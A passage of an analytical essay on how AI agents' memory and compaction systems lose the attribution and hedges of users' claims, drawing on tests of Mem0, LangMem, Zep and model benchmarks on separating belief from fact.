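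Restoring the cue should restore the discount. Kwon's comparison, read in reverse, supports this indirectly for agents, because a model with both the claim and the hedge in its input is in the same position whether the hedge was always there or software has just put it back. Tests of tags added to stored notes are more direct evidence. But a restored cue may come too late if the agent has already written "There is time to get the visa before the deadline" as a separate note, since correcting the deadline note doesn't change the visa note. Psychologists study a similar problem in people, called the continued influence effect, in which misinformation still affects reasoning after it has been corrected. Kwon's comparison doesn't show whether agents revise such dependent notes when a warning reappears.

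Order may matter for agents too, though probably for different reasons than in people. *The continued influence effect and situation models* proposes that people who learn early how credible a source is build this into their understanding of events, while people who learn it late store it separately. Something similar might happen in an agent if its memory system stores a claim as soon as the user makes it and the warning arrives ten messages later, or after the next compaction. However, the two memory products in Kwon's tests did update their notes when they learned later in the conversation that Alice had lost her role. That was new information about Alice, not a reason to distrust whoever had spoken about her, so the prediction about order is still a conjecture for agents.

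The timing should also differ, with an agent's reliance on a claim staying level between memory writes and jumping when a write drops the cue, regardless of how much time has passed. Kwon compared different versions of a claim, so the comparison doesn't show this jump within a single job. A direct test would ask an agent the same question immediately before and after compaction, using claims whose warnings the agent had clearly heeded.

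Finally, some grounds for doubt may be more likely than others to survive when an agent writes to memory. Gillig and Greenwald distinguished discounting a message because of who said it from rejecting it because of a counterargument. When they gave people counterarguments in advance, the trusted source's persuasive advantage no longer shrank over time. For an agent, "Dana often mixes up dates" is a comment on a source, which a summariser could easily treat as chatter, whereas "The organisers' website gives 19 March" is a claim, and a summariser that keeps claims may be more likely to keep it. If so, an agent that checks a doubtful claim straight away and records what it found would be better protected than one that only records the doubt. This is also a conjecture, and the protection would fail if the agent later fetched one date without the other.

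## How a memory write removes the attribution

In a memory write, software assembles text, a model rewrites it according to an instruction, and the software saves the result. A claim can lose its source at any of these steps, even before the model reads the text.

### The text the model receives

Mem0's extraction step starts with plenty of information about sources. According to a May 2026 review of the product's code, also titled *Mem0*, the model receives the new messages, some earlier ones, a summary, related notes already in memory and the date of the conversation. It must also attribute each note, so it is presumably told who wrote each message. When the user writes "I think the deadline is 12 March, Dana mentioned it", the model therefore receives the speaker, the hedge, Dana's name and the date. Anything missing from the note was lost during the rewriting or afterwards.

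Coding agents can lose a source before any summary is written. *Claude Code's Compaction Engine* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, clears old tool results before every call to the model and keeps only the latest five. A full summary is the heaviest of three measures and comes later. Suppose a database query shows that an invoice is unpaid, the agent remarks that the invoice is still unpaid, and the summary comes twenty tool calls later. By then the query result has been cleared and the claim survives only in the agent's remark, so even a careful summariser might credit it to the agent.

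Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends clearing for jobs where "old tool results are no longer needed". An agent that has written down what it learned from a tool result may not need the result to carry on, but it would still need it to show where the claim came from.

Some software protects part of the history. When Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarizes a conversation, the summary replaces everything except the system messages and the original input. A remark about Dana therefore stays word for word if the user makes it in the opening request, but goes into the summary if it comes ten messages later.

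### The instruction the model follows

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Compaction* gives the full default summary prompt, which requires the model to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A model could decide that an attribution such as "Dana mentioned it" would be helpful, but it isn't obviously a state, a next step or a learning.

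Developers can write their own prompt, which replaces the default entirely. One of Anthropic's samples is "Focus on preserving code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions", which makes the summary even less likely to keep sources. Anthropic's newer *Compaction overview* suggests a custom prompt "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs". This works for a missing file name, because the agent soon gets stuck without it. But an agent that has lost the source of a deadline carries on normally, so the developer may never learn that the prompt needs changing.

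Claude Code's prompt is the clearest exception. An unofficial copy of the program, posted as *source dump of claude code*, includes the instruction "List ALL user messages that are not tool results." Anthropic's message format also puts tool results under the "user" label, so the instruction excludes them to separate what a person typed from what a tool returned. A model that follows it should carry over the sentence about Dana, although it could still paraphrase it.

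Another part of the same prompt covers the files that the agent examined or changed, so code tends to stay linked to its file. *Claude Code's Compaction Engine* lists no section for web pages or database queries. That suits a coding agent, which needs file names to do its job, but an agent that mostly reads web pages would need an equivalent list of pages.

Extraction prompts make the source more likely to be lost, because each note has to make sense alone. The default prompt in one of Kwon's tests instructs the model to write "short standalone statements" that "a later agent can rely on". To make a sentence standalone, a model replaces "I" and "it" with names and removes the surrounding conversation. Unless the prompt specifies otherwise, the model is likely to also remove who made the statement.

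In an example from *The Field Guide to AI Memory*, published by the memory software company MemoryPlugin, a customer agrees to a delivery but adds that they moved to Berlin in March and want it sent to the new address. The guide's ideal note is "User moved to Berlin in March 2026". "User" identifies only the person the claim is about, though it could be mistaken for an attribution. The note would read the same if a courier had reported the move.

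Mem0's *Custom Instructions* includes a sample in which a customer's complaint, "My order #12345 hasn't arrived yet", becomes "Order #12345 not received", which could be an entry from the warehouse. An agent that handles refunds might reasonably treat a complaint and a warehouse entry differently. In the same guide, Mem0 tells developers to "Avoid extra keys; only return facts to simplify downstream parsing." A key is a named field in the model's output, so a developer who follows this advice leaves no field for the source, which can then be recorded only in the wording of the fact itself.

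Other prompts are meant to filter claims by how certain they are. The prompt for MenteDB, a small memory product, instructs the model to extract "ANY confirmed information stated as true". The model usually has only the conversation as evidence, so "confirmed" may just mean that somebody sounded sure. A model that interprets the word strictly would leave out the user's half-remembered deadline, which is safer than storing it as a fact, but one that interprets it loosely would store the deadline as confirmed.

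### What the software saves and returns

Even when a model records a source correctly, the agent may never receive it. According to the code review, Mem0's extraction model returns an attribution with each new note, but the search function didn't return that attribution until version 2.0.8, released on 24 June 2026. Mem0's release notes, *SDK & Tools*, list the change among the bug fixes.

Returning the field is useful only if the developer passes it to the agent. The sample program on the package page for *Mem0* fetches three notes and puts only their text in the agent's prompt, under the heading "User Memories". A developer who copied this program would discard the attribution even with the newer version.

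The attribution field also seems mainly to distinguish the user's statements from the assistant's, so it would not preserve Dana's name. The reviewer found that the default records are not enough to work out exactly which part of a message a note came from. Mem0 keeps a history of changes to each note after it enters memory, but this history doesn't show what the note was based on.

### Why bare notes score well

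The paper *Mem0* describes the product as extracting "salient information", and in practice developers judge salience by whether an agent can later answer questions. The package page reports that Mem0's April 2026 version scored 92.5 on LoCoMo, a test with questions about long conversations, up from 71.4. It used about 7,000 tokens and 0.88 seconds per question. These measures are sensible, but a system can do well on all of them without recording where any memory came from. Kwon makes the same argument in *FACTWASH* about compression methods in general, which researchers usually judge by accuracy, speed and token count.

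Suppose a test includes the question "When is the deadline?" and the answer key has "12 March". The agent could answer from either of these notes:

- The deadline is 12 March.
- The user thinks the deadline is 12 March because Dana mentioned it.

Both notes earn full marks, but the first has 5 words and the second has 12. Mem0 ran its tests with a limit of 200 notes per question. At these lengths, 200 bare notes would take up 1,000 words and 200 attributed ones 2,400. The longer note could lower the score if it led the agent to answer "probably 12 March, but check with Dana" when the expected answer was a date.

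A designer who cares only about a question-and-answer test should keep attributions if *q* × *v* > *c*, where *q* is the share of questions that an agent can answer only with the source, *v* is the value of one more right answer, and *c* is the cost per question of reading the extra words. If no question depends on the source, *q* is zero, and dropping attributions is better however cheap tokens are. In real use, the source is valuable largely because it prevents mistakes that the test doesn't count, such as booking a flight for the wrong week.

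Search also gives designers little reason to keep the source. Memory products commonly turn each note into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and rank notes by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon measured how similar the embeddings of several versions of a claim were to that of the flat sentence "Alice's clearance is admin", on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. A version with "probably" scored 0.91 and one attributed to a user scored 0.95. An equally confident paraphrase scored 0.90, so the hedge and the attribution made no more difference than ordinary rewording.

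A simple classifier could separate hedged from unhedged versions without error, so the embeddings still contained the hedge, but similarity search makes little use of it. This means the loss happens in the rewriting step, and it suggests that search neither raises nor lowers a memory's ranking for naming its source. The pressure to reduce token count and improve accuracy is more direct, although Kwon infers it from how researchers score these systems. An experiment that changed the scoring and then counted the surviving attributions would be more convincing.

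### How often stores drop the source

Kwon compared Mem0 with LangMem, a similar product from the software company LangChain, and with a store that saved every message word for word. When a user mentioned in passing that Alice had become an administrator, Mem0 and LangMem stored the remark as a plain statement of fact every time, and the word-for-word store never did. In one message, the user complained about a broken coffee machine and added that "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon". LangMem stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin last week." The note omits that the claim came from a user, and "last week" will suggest the wrong date to anyone who reads it a month later.

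None of the five wordings contains a word like "probably" or "apparently", although Kwon describes these remarks as hedged. "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" is casual but not uncertain. The comparison therefore shows that the products dropped the speaker, not a hedge. It also favours the word-for-word store, which puts "user:" in front of each message. Kwon's scoring counts "user:" as an attribution, so the store was almost certain to pass.

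The same problem affects a follow-up test in which Kwon ran Mem0 with four extraction models. All four stored the claim without any mark of uncertainty in four or five cases out of five. Kwon takes this as evidence that extraction in general removes hedges, but a faithful note of an unhedged remark would have no hedge either. The models differed more on attribution, which they dropped in two, four, five and five cases. GPT-4o-mini dropped it least often, sometimes writing "a user noted". Kwon considers the attribution count the noisier of the two measures, and five cases per model is very few, but the result suggests that losing the speaker isn't inevitable.

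Zep stores claims as dated links between people and things, and revises them as new information arrives. Kwon tested it with real hedges in claims about twelve people. Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a flat fact, but when the message attributed the claim to somebody, it dropped the attribution all twelve times. It also turned "rumor has it" into a plain statement for eleven of the twelve people.

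Zep handled "probably" well and hearsay badly, and Dana's deadline involves both. Zep does keep the original message alongside the new fact, so the source is still recoverable. Zep also warns in its documentation page *Facts* that a fact's date fields "do not establish that the source content or the derived fact is true".

For *FACTWASH*, Kwon gave Mem0 ten messages that were clearly hearsay. Mem0 stored nothing for two of them. Of the eight notes it wrote, an automatic checker flagged five as having lost something. With so few notes, the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 86%. The checker also wrongly flagged one of five notes made from confident, well-sourced messages.

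| Store | What the user's message contained | Notes that lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | A casual remark, no hedge | Speaker: 10 of 10 |
| LangMem | A casual remark, no hedge | Speaker: 10 of 10 |
| Word-for-word store | A casual remark, no hedge | Speaker: 0 of 10 |
| Mem0 with four other setups | A casual remark, no hedge | Speaker: 2, 4, 5 and 5 of 5 |
| Zep | "Probably" | Hedge: 0 of 12 |
| Zep | A named or described source | Attribution: 12 of 12 |
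| Zep | "Rumor has it" | Hearsay marker: 11 of 12 |
| Mem0 2.0.7 | Hearsay, usually with a hedge | Flagged by a checker: 5 of 8 |

Every figure in the table comes from tests by Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, on short invented messages, nearly all about a fictional Alice. The figures are good evidence that popular products can drop sources without an attack, but weak evidence of how often this happens to ordinary users. There is little work by other people, though *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that models compressing text for memory lost a claim's "unverified" status more often than models writing summaries did.

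### How often the loss would mislead someone

A note can drop its source without misleading anyone. To see how often the loss matters, Kwon labelled notes by hand for *FACTWASH*, asking whether each would mislead a later reader. The first set came from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's correspondence. Kwon chose threads with quoted or forwarded messages and had a model extract 1,415 notes with a generic prompt. The automatic checker flagged 406. Kwon drew 300 notes, half of them flagged, and labelled 101 without knowing which ones the checker had flagged. Seven were ambiguous or malformed, leaving 94.

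Only two (7%) of the 29 notes that Kwon judged bad had lost a hedge, a source, a "not" or a limit on the claim's scope. A more typical failure was the note "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", which came from an email asking them both whether the logistics team could build a report.

The result was very different for conversations that Kwon wrote to contain hearsay. Of 20 bad notes from these conversations, 11 (55%) had lost their standing in one of those ways. The other nine had other errors.

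Both percentages are shares of the bad notes, not of all notes. The two email cases make up about 2% of the 94 usable email notes. That 2% isn't an estimate for the whole archive, because Kwon sampled flagged notes at a higher rate (37%) than the others (15%). For the conversations, Kwon mentions a set of 44 real notes, 20 of them bad. In that set, 25% of all the notes had lost their standing in a misleading way, if the 20 bad notes are the same 20 behind the 55%.

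The gap between 55% in the gossip conversations and 7% in the business emails is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0005). But the two sets differ in more than their subject. Kwon labelled the conversations earlier, and labelled all of them instead of a blind sample. Because Kwon wrote them to contain hearsay, 55% is closer to a ceiling than to a typical rate. The labels are also noisy. When Kwon relabelled 40 of the notes, only 28 of the new labels matched the originals, and Kwon was stricter the second time. It seems safe to conclude that lost standing is a bigger share of the problem in gossip than in business email, but how much bigger is uncertain.

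The email result doesn't mean that extraction preserved the sources. The checker found something missing in more than a quarter of the 1,415 notes, though Kwon judged only about a third of the flagged notes in the sample to be bad. Kwon's explanation is that the missing words usually belonged to claims nobody disputed. If so, the risk depends on what people tell the agent. An agent that files routine correspondence can lose most attributions without serious harm, but an agent can't if its users tell it who has been promoted or what Dana said about a deadline.

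### What repeated rewriting adds

Each new summary builds on the previous one, so if one summary leaves out the source of a claim, later summaries will lack it too unless the model goes back to the original.

This matters most for systems that are fairly careful. A store that drops every speaker on the first write leaves nothing for later rewrites to remove. But if a summariser drops one in ten of the remaining attributions each time, 41% will have gone after five rounds and 65% after ten. (The one in ten is invented, and the calculation treats every round as an independent risk. In practice, an attribution that is central to its sentence might survive many rounds, and one in a trailing clause might not survive the first.)

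The loss can also be gradual. The user's original remark might go through these versions:

1. The user thinks the deadline is 12 March, which Dana mentioned.
2. According to Dana, the deadline is 12 March.
3. The deadline is 12 March.

Each version is a fair summary of the one before, if brevity is the aim. The second version has already lost the user's doubt, and it reads as if the agent heard from Dana directly. Someone who compared only the last two versions would see that a name was removed but couldn't tell that "thinks" had been removed earlier.

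Kwon traced three such chains with the automatic checker from *FACTWASH*. When the wording stayed within its vocabulary, the checker identified the step where the last hedge or attribution disappeared. In a chain of paraphrases, the sentences drifted too far from the original for the checker to match, so it reported them as uncheckable. Three chains are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that repeatedly rewording a claim makes its history easier to lose and harder to check.

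Something similar can happen to stored notes. An older Mem0 prompt, in Mem0's *custom update memory prompt*, tells the model to keep whichever has the most information when a new fact and an existing note "convey" the same thing. Suppose memory contains "The user thinks the deadline may be 12 March" and the new fact is "The deadline for the Lisbon conference is 12 March". A model could easily decide that the second is more informative because it names the conference, and discard the first, which is the only version that records any doubt.

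In April 2026, Mem0 stopped overwriting old notes by default and began storing new notes beside them. This protects the version that expresses doubt from deletion, but the agent may still see only the version that states the claim as fact. Kwon's similarity figures suggest that a search would not strongly favor either one.

A claim can still lose its source when a system adds notes without rewriting them. After each reply, the sample program on Mem0's package page sends the whole exchange back for extraction, including the agent's answer and the notes it drew on. Mem0 instructs its extraction model not to store information that the agent is only repeating, but it also gives information from the agent "equal weight" when the agent confirms an action. Suppose the agent reads the bare note about the deadline and tells the user, "I've booked your visa appointment for 20 February, in time for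 the 12 March deadline." Because the booking is new, the model may well store the whole sentence. If it does, memory contains the deadline twice, and the second copy comes from the agent.

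## What becomes of a user's claim

When an agent saves a user's claim without recording where it came from, the harm depends partly on whether the user was in a position to know. Suppose a user writes "I'd rather fly in the morning" and later "I think the deadline is 12 March, Dana mentioned it." The agent might save these as "Prefers morning flights" and "The deadline is 12 March". The first note loses almost nothing, because users know their own preferences best. The second leaves out that the user was unsure and had heard the date from Dana, so an agent reading it later would see no reason to check the date.

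### What a user can vouch for

Users know their own wishes best and are good sources on their own experiences. If a user says a hotel was too noisy to sleep in, the agent has no better source on how they slept, though "the hotel has thin walls" would only be their guess at the cause. On most other subjects, users are passing on reports. These subjects include facts about the world (the deadline), other people's decisions ("the client has agreed to the price") and permissions the user can't grant ("Alice has admin access").

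A user can grant a permission or report one. If the money is the user's own, saying "You can spend up to €500 on the flight" makes it true. "My manager says I can spend up to €500" reports a decision that the manager can change without telling the agent. A summary could easily reduce both to "The flight budget is €500".

Some memory designs already sort notes along these lines. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users over time, separates a "user_profile", which holds the user's preferences, goals and constraints, from "facts", which are stable and which a third party could verify. A fact must originate in something the user said, not in the agent's own output or a tool result. This rule excludes the agent's guesses, but Dana's deadline still counts as a fact because a third party could verify the date, even though nobody has.

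Notes about wishes can also be wrong, because agents often infer a wish from behaviour. The rules in *DyadMem* include the warning that "one action is not a habit". *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that a preference confirmed across many conversations and a passing remark usually enter memory in the same form, so the agent can't weigh one against the other. The records in *HabitusMem* have four parts (claim, evidence, scope and status), which would let an agent distinguish a user who has turned down a brand of wine many times from one who did so once.

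Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a memory-writing prompt in *EvoMemState* that separates what is true of the user from what is true of the world, and says that a user's preferences don't make evidence less true. They also compared ten memory systems on a benchmark that measures sycophancy, which means going along with the user at the expense of accuracy. The sycophancy rate ranged from 38% to 71% when a small open model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and from 32% to 63% with GPT-4o-mini. Their own system had the lowest rate with both models, but it differs from the others in many ways, so the prompt may not be the cause.

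### Why "the user believes it" is a different note

"The user believes the deadline is 12 March" and "The deadline is 12 March" contain the same date, but an agent should behave differently depending on which one it reads.

| Later event | "The deadline is 12 March" | "The user believes the deadline is 12 March" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to book a flight | It books | It checks the date or asks first |
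| The organisers' website gives 19 March | Two facts conflict, and the agent has to pick one | Both notes can be true, and the user needs to hear about the mistake |
| The user asks, "What date did I give you?" | The agent can't tell whether the user gave one | 12 March, whether or not it is right |
| The agent has to guess when the user will finish the paper | The note doesn't help unless the user knows the date | Probably by 12 March |

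Philosophers call knowledge "factive", meaning that nobody can know something false. If the user *knows* that the deadline is 12 March, then it is 12 March. But people can believe false things, so a model that rewrites "the user believes the deadline is 12 March" as "the deadline is 12 March" draws an invalid conclusion. A model can also refuse to accept that someone believes something because it is false.

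### How well models separate belief from fact

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested for the reverse mistake in *Belief in the Machine*, using KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In the most relevant task, the model reads "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. The 15 models tested confirmed the user's own false beliefs only 54.4% of the time, but other people's false beliefs 80.7% of the time. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true first-person beliefs and 64.4% of false ones.

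The models in KaBLE and an agent with a bare note both confuse whether a claim is true with whether the user believes it, but they err in opposite directions. The models denied that the user held a belief because the claim was false, whereas the agent accepts a claim as true because somebody once believed it.

A version covering 24 models appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. A press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, barely better than older models (38.6%). The models tended to correct the user instead of answering. The abstract of the journal paper adds that DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored over 90% on true beliefs but 14.4% on false ones.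 With third-person beliefs, such as "Mary believes that…", the gap for newer models was only 1.6%. This is encouraging for memory, because a note such as "The user believes the deadline is 12 March" is in the third person. Writing the note is probably harder than reading it, since the model has to work from the user's first-person "I think".

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person task on ten open models and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. On average, models did 28 percentage points worse on false claims than on true ones with "I believe", and 50 points worse with "I vaguely remember", a phrase people use for half-remembered deadlines. With "I seriously doubt", they did 14 points better on the false claims.

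The differences between models were just as large. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93–97% of false beliefs, depending on the order of the answer options. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a newer model, confirmed 33–36%, though newer models won't necessarily confirm fewer.

Nguyen and Salim also found that models answered questions about false beliefs correctly 25.1% of the time when their written reasoning checked whether the claim was true, and 75.8% of the time when it didn't. To test whether the checking caused the errors, they added an instruction that the job was to answer a question about the user's stated belief, not to fact-check it. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". An instruction to check the facts instead lowered accuracy to 37.2%. Most of these models could identify the user's belief but were judging whether it was true.

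This suggests that an extraction prompt should ask the model to record what the user believes and leave the judging for later. Nguyen and Salim worry that note-taking assistants may correct statements the user wanted them to keep, but they also point out that the same instruction could suppress a correction the user needs. They tested single questions rather than long conversations, and they did not test closed models.

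*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (October 2026) tested newer closed models on a related skill, tracking the world and what people in it believe. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.0% on the state of a household and 71.2% on what somebody believed about it. Its score on beliefs rose to 92.3% when the prompt spelled out who had access to which information. It erred most often when a person had learned nothing new and their belief should have stayed the same (35.7% wrong, against 7.6% when the belief should have changed). It seems that the model attributed its own knowledge to the person. GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 95% on both the household's state and beliefs. On another set of tasks, Claude scored higher on beliefs, at 100% against 92.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

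A 2026 forum post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, uses a stricter score that counts a question only if the model gets every variant right. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023 and GPT-5.5 scores 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. Current models are much better at separating belief from fact than the KaBLE headlines suggest, but not reliable enough for a designer to assume they always will.

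### One false claim, worded seven ways

A model that can answer questions about beliefs might still ignore the distinction between belief and fact when it has to act. Kwon tested this with an agent that controls access to files and systems. Each person has one of four clearance levels, in ascending order: viewer, editor, admin and owner. The agent must grant each request, deny it, or escalate it if it can't reliably determine the person's clearance. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory contains one sentence implying that she is an admin. Kwon varied only the wording of that sentence.

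Kwon put the sentence directly into the prompt, without a memory product, and sent each of five models 72 requests per wording. The table shows the share of requests for which the agent wrongly gave Alice access.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
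| "A user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "System of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "A user thinks" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The score of 0.81 recurs because of the mix of requests in the test and because every model that got it treated Alice as a genuine admin, so the informative scores are the ones that differ from it. When Kwon gave three of the models requests at each level above viewer, they granted the editor and admin requests and refused the owner requests.

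When the wording was confident, attributing the claim to a user made much difference only for Haiku. For the other models, "a user states" had almost the same effect as a flat statement, even though a user's word is a poor basis for giving out someone else's access. "Probably" had a much larger effect, reducing the rate at which models gave out access to zero for both Claude models and by at least half for the rest.

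"A user thinks" did better still, with no wrongful grants. It names the same vague source as "a user states", so the verb must account for most of the difference. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, found that phrases like "John thinks" make both people and models more likely to assume that John is wrong. A note in the form "the user thinks" may therefore convey caution without a separate "probably".

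However, that phrase did not work on every model in Kwon's second task, where the agent approved expenses against a remaining budget and the figure in its memory was too high. The flat, attributed and "system of record" versions all led to wrong approvals at the same rate, 0.38. "A user thinks" lowered this to 0.15 for Sonnet and Qwen, but only to 0.33 for Haiku, and not at all for GPT-4o-mini or Llama. Only a remark that nobody had ever reconciled the figure worked on every model (0.00 to 0.05). Perhaps models tend to use a number in a calculation without questioning it.

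Kwon also reversed the test, in case the models were just biased toward granting requests. This time Alice was an admin, but the memory listed her as only a viewer. When the memory was a flat statement, all three models tested wrongly denied every request. When it included "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama escalated instead of denying, as the agent's instructions called for. GPT-4o-mini still denied every request. It may have ignored the hedge, but a cautious agent might also refuse access when unsure, so this result is weaker evidence about GPT-4o-mini than the result from the other half of the test.

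### Hedges that agents ignore

Hearsay phrases, which mark a claim as second-hand, were the weakest hedges. Kwon averaged the rate of wrongful grants within each group of hedges. Across the five models, the averages ranged from 0.00 to 0.13 for "probably", "may" and "might", from 0.00 to 0.27 for explicit warnings such as "this has not been confirmed", and from 0.27 to 0.54 for hearsay. "Alice is reportedly an admin" led to wrongful grants at a rate of 0.81 on four of the five models, the same as the unhedged statement, and 0.68 on Llama.

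Hearsay phrases also varied in strength. In a smaller test where the flat statement scored 0.85, "I heard" scored 0.00 with Sonnet, 0.25 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.85 with Llama. "Someone said", probably the nearest match to "Dana mentioned it", scored between 0.35 and 0.45. "Sources say" scored 0.85 with all three, perhaps because newspapers use it for things they are fairly sure of.

More capable models did better. GPT-5.4 cut wrongful grants to 0.05 for hearsay and to zero for the other two groups, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini still scored 0.41 for hearsay. GPT-5.4 is older than the GPT-6.1 Sol used in the household test, so the problem may be shrinking in the most capable models. But developers often run memory and routine decisions on cheaper models, where wrongful grants were still common.

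Kwon read the reasons the agents gave for granting access when the memory contained the word "reportedly". GPT-4o-mini and Llama treated the word as a hedge in 0 of 19 grants. They repeated that Alice was reportedly an admin, concluded that her clearance was sufficient, and granted the request. In 18 of its 19 grants, Sonnet mentioned the problem before granting access, noting for example that the clearance came from memory and not from a verified source.

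The note needs stronger wording if a model misses the hedge, but better wording may not help when the model sees the hedge and overrides it. In that case, the model needs a stricter rule about how much evidence an action requires. However, Kwon found the mentions by searching for keywords, and a model's stated reasons may not show how it reached its decision.

### When the user was right at the time

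A hedge protects only against claims that were doubtful when the user made them. In Kwon's conversations about Alice losing the admin role, the user's remark was true at first. To test how the resulting notes would affect decisions, Kwon had Sonnet use Mem0's and LangMem's notes to decide requests. Each product had 16 requests when the conversation included the change and 16 when it didn't.

Sonnet never wrongly granted access when the conversation had included the change. When the change had happened elsewhere, it wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with Mem0's notes and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem's. The samples are small, but the notes make the cause fairly clear. One of Mem0's gave an approximate date for Alice's promotion and added that she was "now handling deploys" (software releases) for her team. The date could have led Sonnet to question whether this was still true, but "now"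 makes the note sound current whenever anyone reads it.

A user's claims about permissions and other people's decisions are risky in two ways. The user may have been wrong to begin with, and even if they were right, they may never hear that things have changed. An administrator who revokes Alice's access, for example, doesn't have to tell the user, let alone the agent. Users' own wishes go out of date too, but users will often say when they have changed their minds.

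### Reasons to keep the attribution anyway

Most of the danger in Kwon's tests came from losing the hedge on a claim, while losing the attribution did little damage. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a memory system short of space should keep "probably" and drop "a user states". They are also a real problem for the idea that source amnesia is what makes agents' memories dangerous.

Still, attribution had little chance to affect the agent's decisions in these tests. "A user" is an anonymous source with no track record, and the agent had no information that users are unreliable about clearances. Kwon tested claims with no source, an ordinary source and an impressive one, but none from a source that the agent had reason to distrust. The agent also made each decision only once and learned nothing more about the claim's source afterwards.

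In a long job, new information often arrives after the agent has stored a claim. Suppose the user writes in February, "Ignore Dana's dates, she was looking at last year's programme." An agent that stored "Dana mentioned that the deadline is 12 March" can find that note and anything else attributed to her, but one that stored "The deadline is 12 March. Abstracts are due on 3 February. The dinner is on the 14th" can't tell which of these to withdraw. Adding "probably" to each note wouldn't help much, because the agent still couldn't tell which dates came from Dana.

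Attribution also reduces how much an agent has to check. In a memory of 100 notes, 60 might record the user's own wishes, 25 might come from a database the agent queried today, and 15 might be the user's reports of other people's decisions. The wishes are mostly recognisable from their content. Without sources, the other 40 look alike, so the agent has to check them all or risk relying on a false one. With sources, it can check only the 15 reports. Checking is worthwhile, since Kwon found that agents decided correctly once they had a reliable directory to compare the memory with. Even a wish can be ambiguous without its source. "No meetings on Fridays" might be the user's own preference or an employer's rule that the user can't waive.

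Models do take sources into account when two claims conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the models had to choose which version to believe. The researchers measured how much adding sources shifted each model's choice, and showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first table. All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Most ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

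This fits Kwon's results better than it first appears. Kwon's agent had one claim and no conflicting one, so the source could only have made it hesitate. Schuster and colleagues also offered a third answer, "Can't be answered". Most models seldom chose it, and adding sources changed that only slightly and in no consistent direction. These models seem to use a source to settle a disagreement, and rarely as a reason to hold back.

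If an agent prefers a claim with any source to a claim with none, it could choose "a user states that the deadline is 12 March" over an unattributed "The deadline is 19 March" that originally came from the organisers' website. Partial attribution may therefore be worse than none when the notes that lost their sources are the reliable ones.

Schuster and colleagues could also reverse the models' preferences by repeating the claim from the less credible source. An agent's memory can repeat a claim by accident if it stores the agent's own replies. A fine-tuning method cut the bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources, including for types of source that weren't in the training data. Developers can therefore train a model to pay more consistent attention to where a claim came from, but this doesn't help when the agent's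 notes omit the source. That is perhaps the best argument for recording sources, even though today's models mostly ignore them.

### When the claim gets the wrong owner

Recording a source helps only if the source is correct. In a conversation, the most likely mistake is confusing the user with the agent, since they write most of the text.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a long session in which a user and a model wrote a document together. The user asked whether "we" were sneaking another section into the methodology. The model replied, "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section", attributing the joint work to the user alone. In another case, the user said they would rejoin a software framework in the future but had to get away from it today. The model agreed warmly and announced a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", as if the user opposed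 what they had just promised to do. Bensen showed this exchange to models from ten families, and none spotted the reversal without help.

These are two anecdotes from one person's sessions, and a shift from "we" to "you" could just be loose phrasing. But they show what a summariser might have to work with. A summary made after the second exchange could faithfully report that the user had decided against rejoining the framework, because the transcript contains a confident statement that they had and no objection to it.

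Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, measured the confusion directly with a word-pair task like the one Garrison and colleagues gave to people. The model either received both words of a pair and had to copy the second, or received only the first and had to supply the second itself. It then had to say whether the second word had been given to it or generated by it. All six models were older open ones (four versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4), so the results may not apply to the models behind today's leading agents.

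When asked immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. When they worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources, accuracy fell to 66% for the words they had been given and 48% for their own. In half of these delayed runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right. Without feedback, the gap was wider, with accuracy at 76% for given words and 38% for their own.

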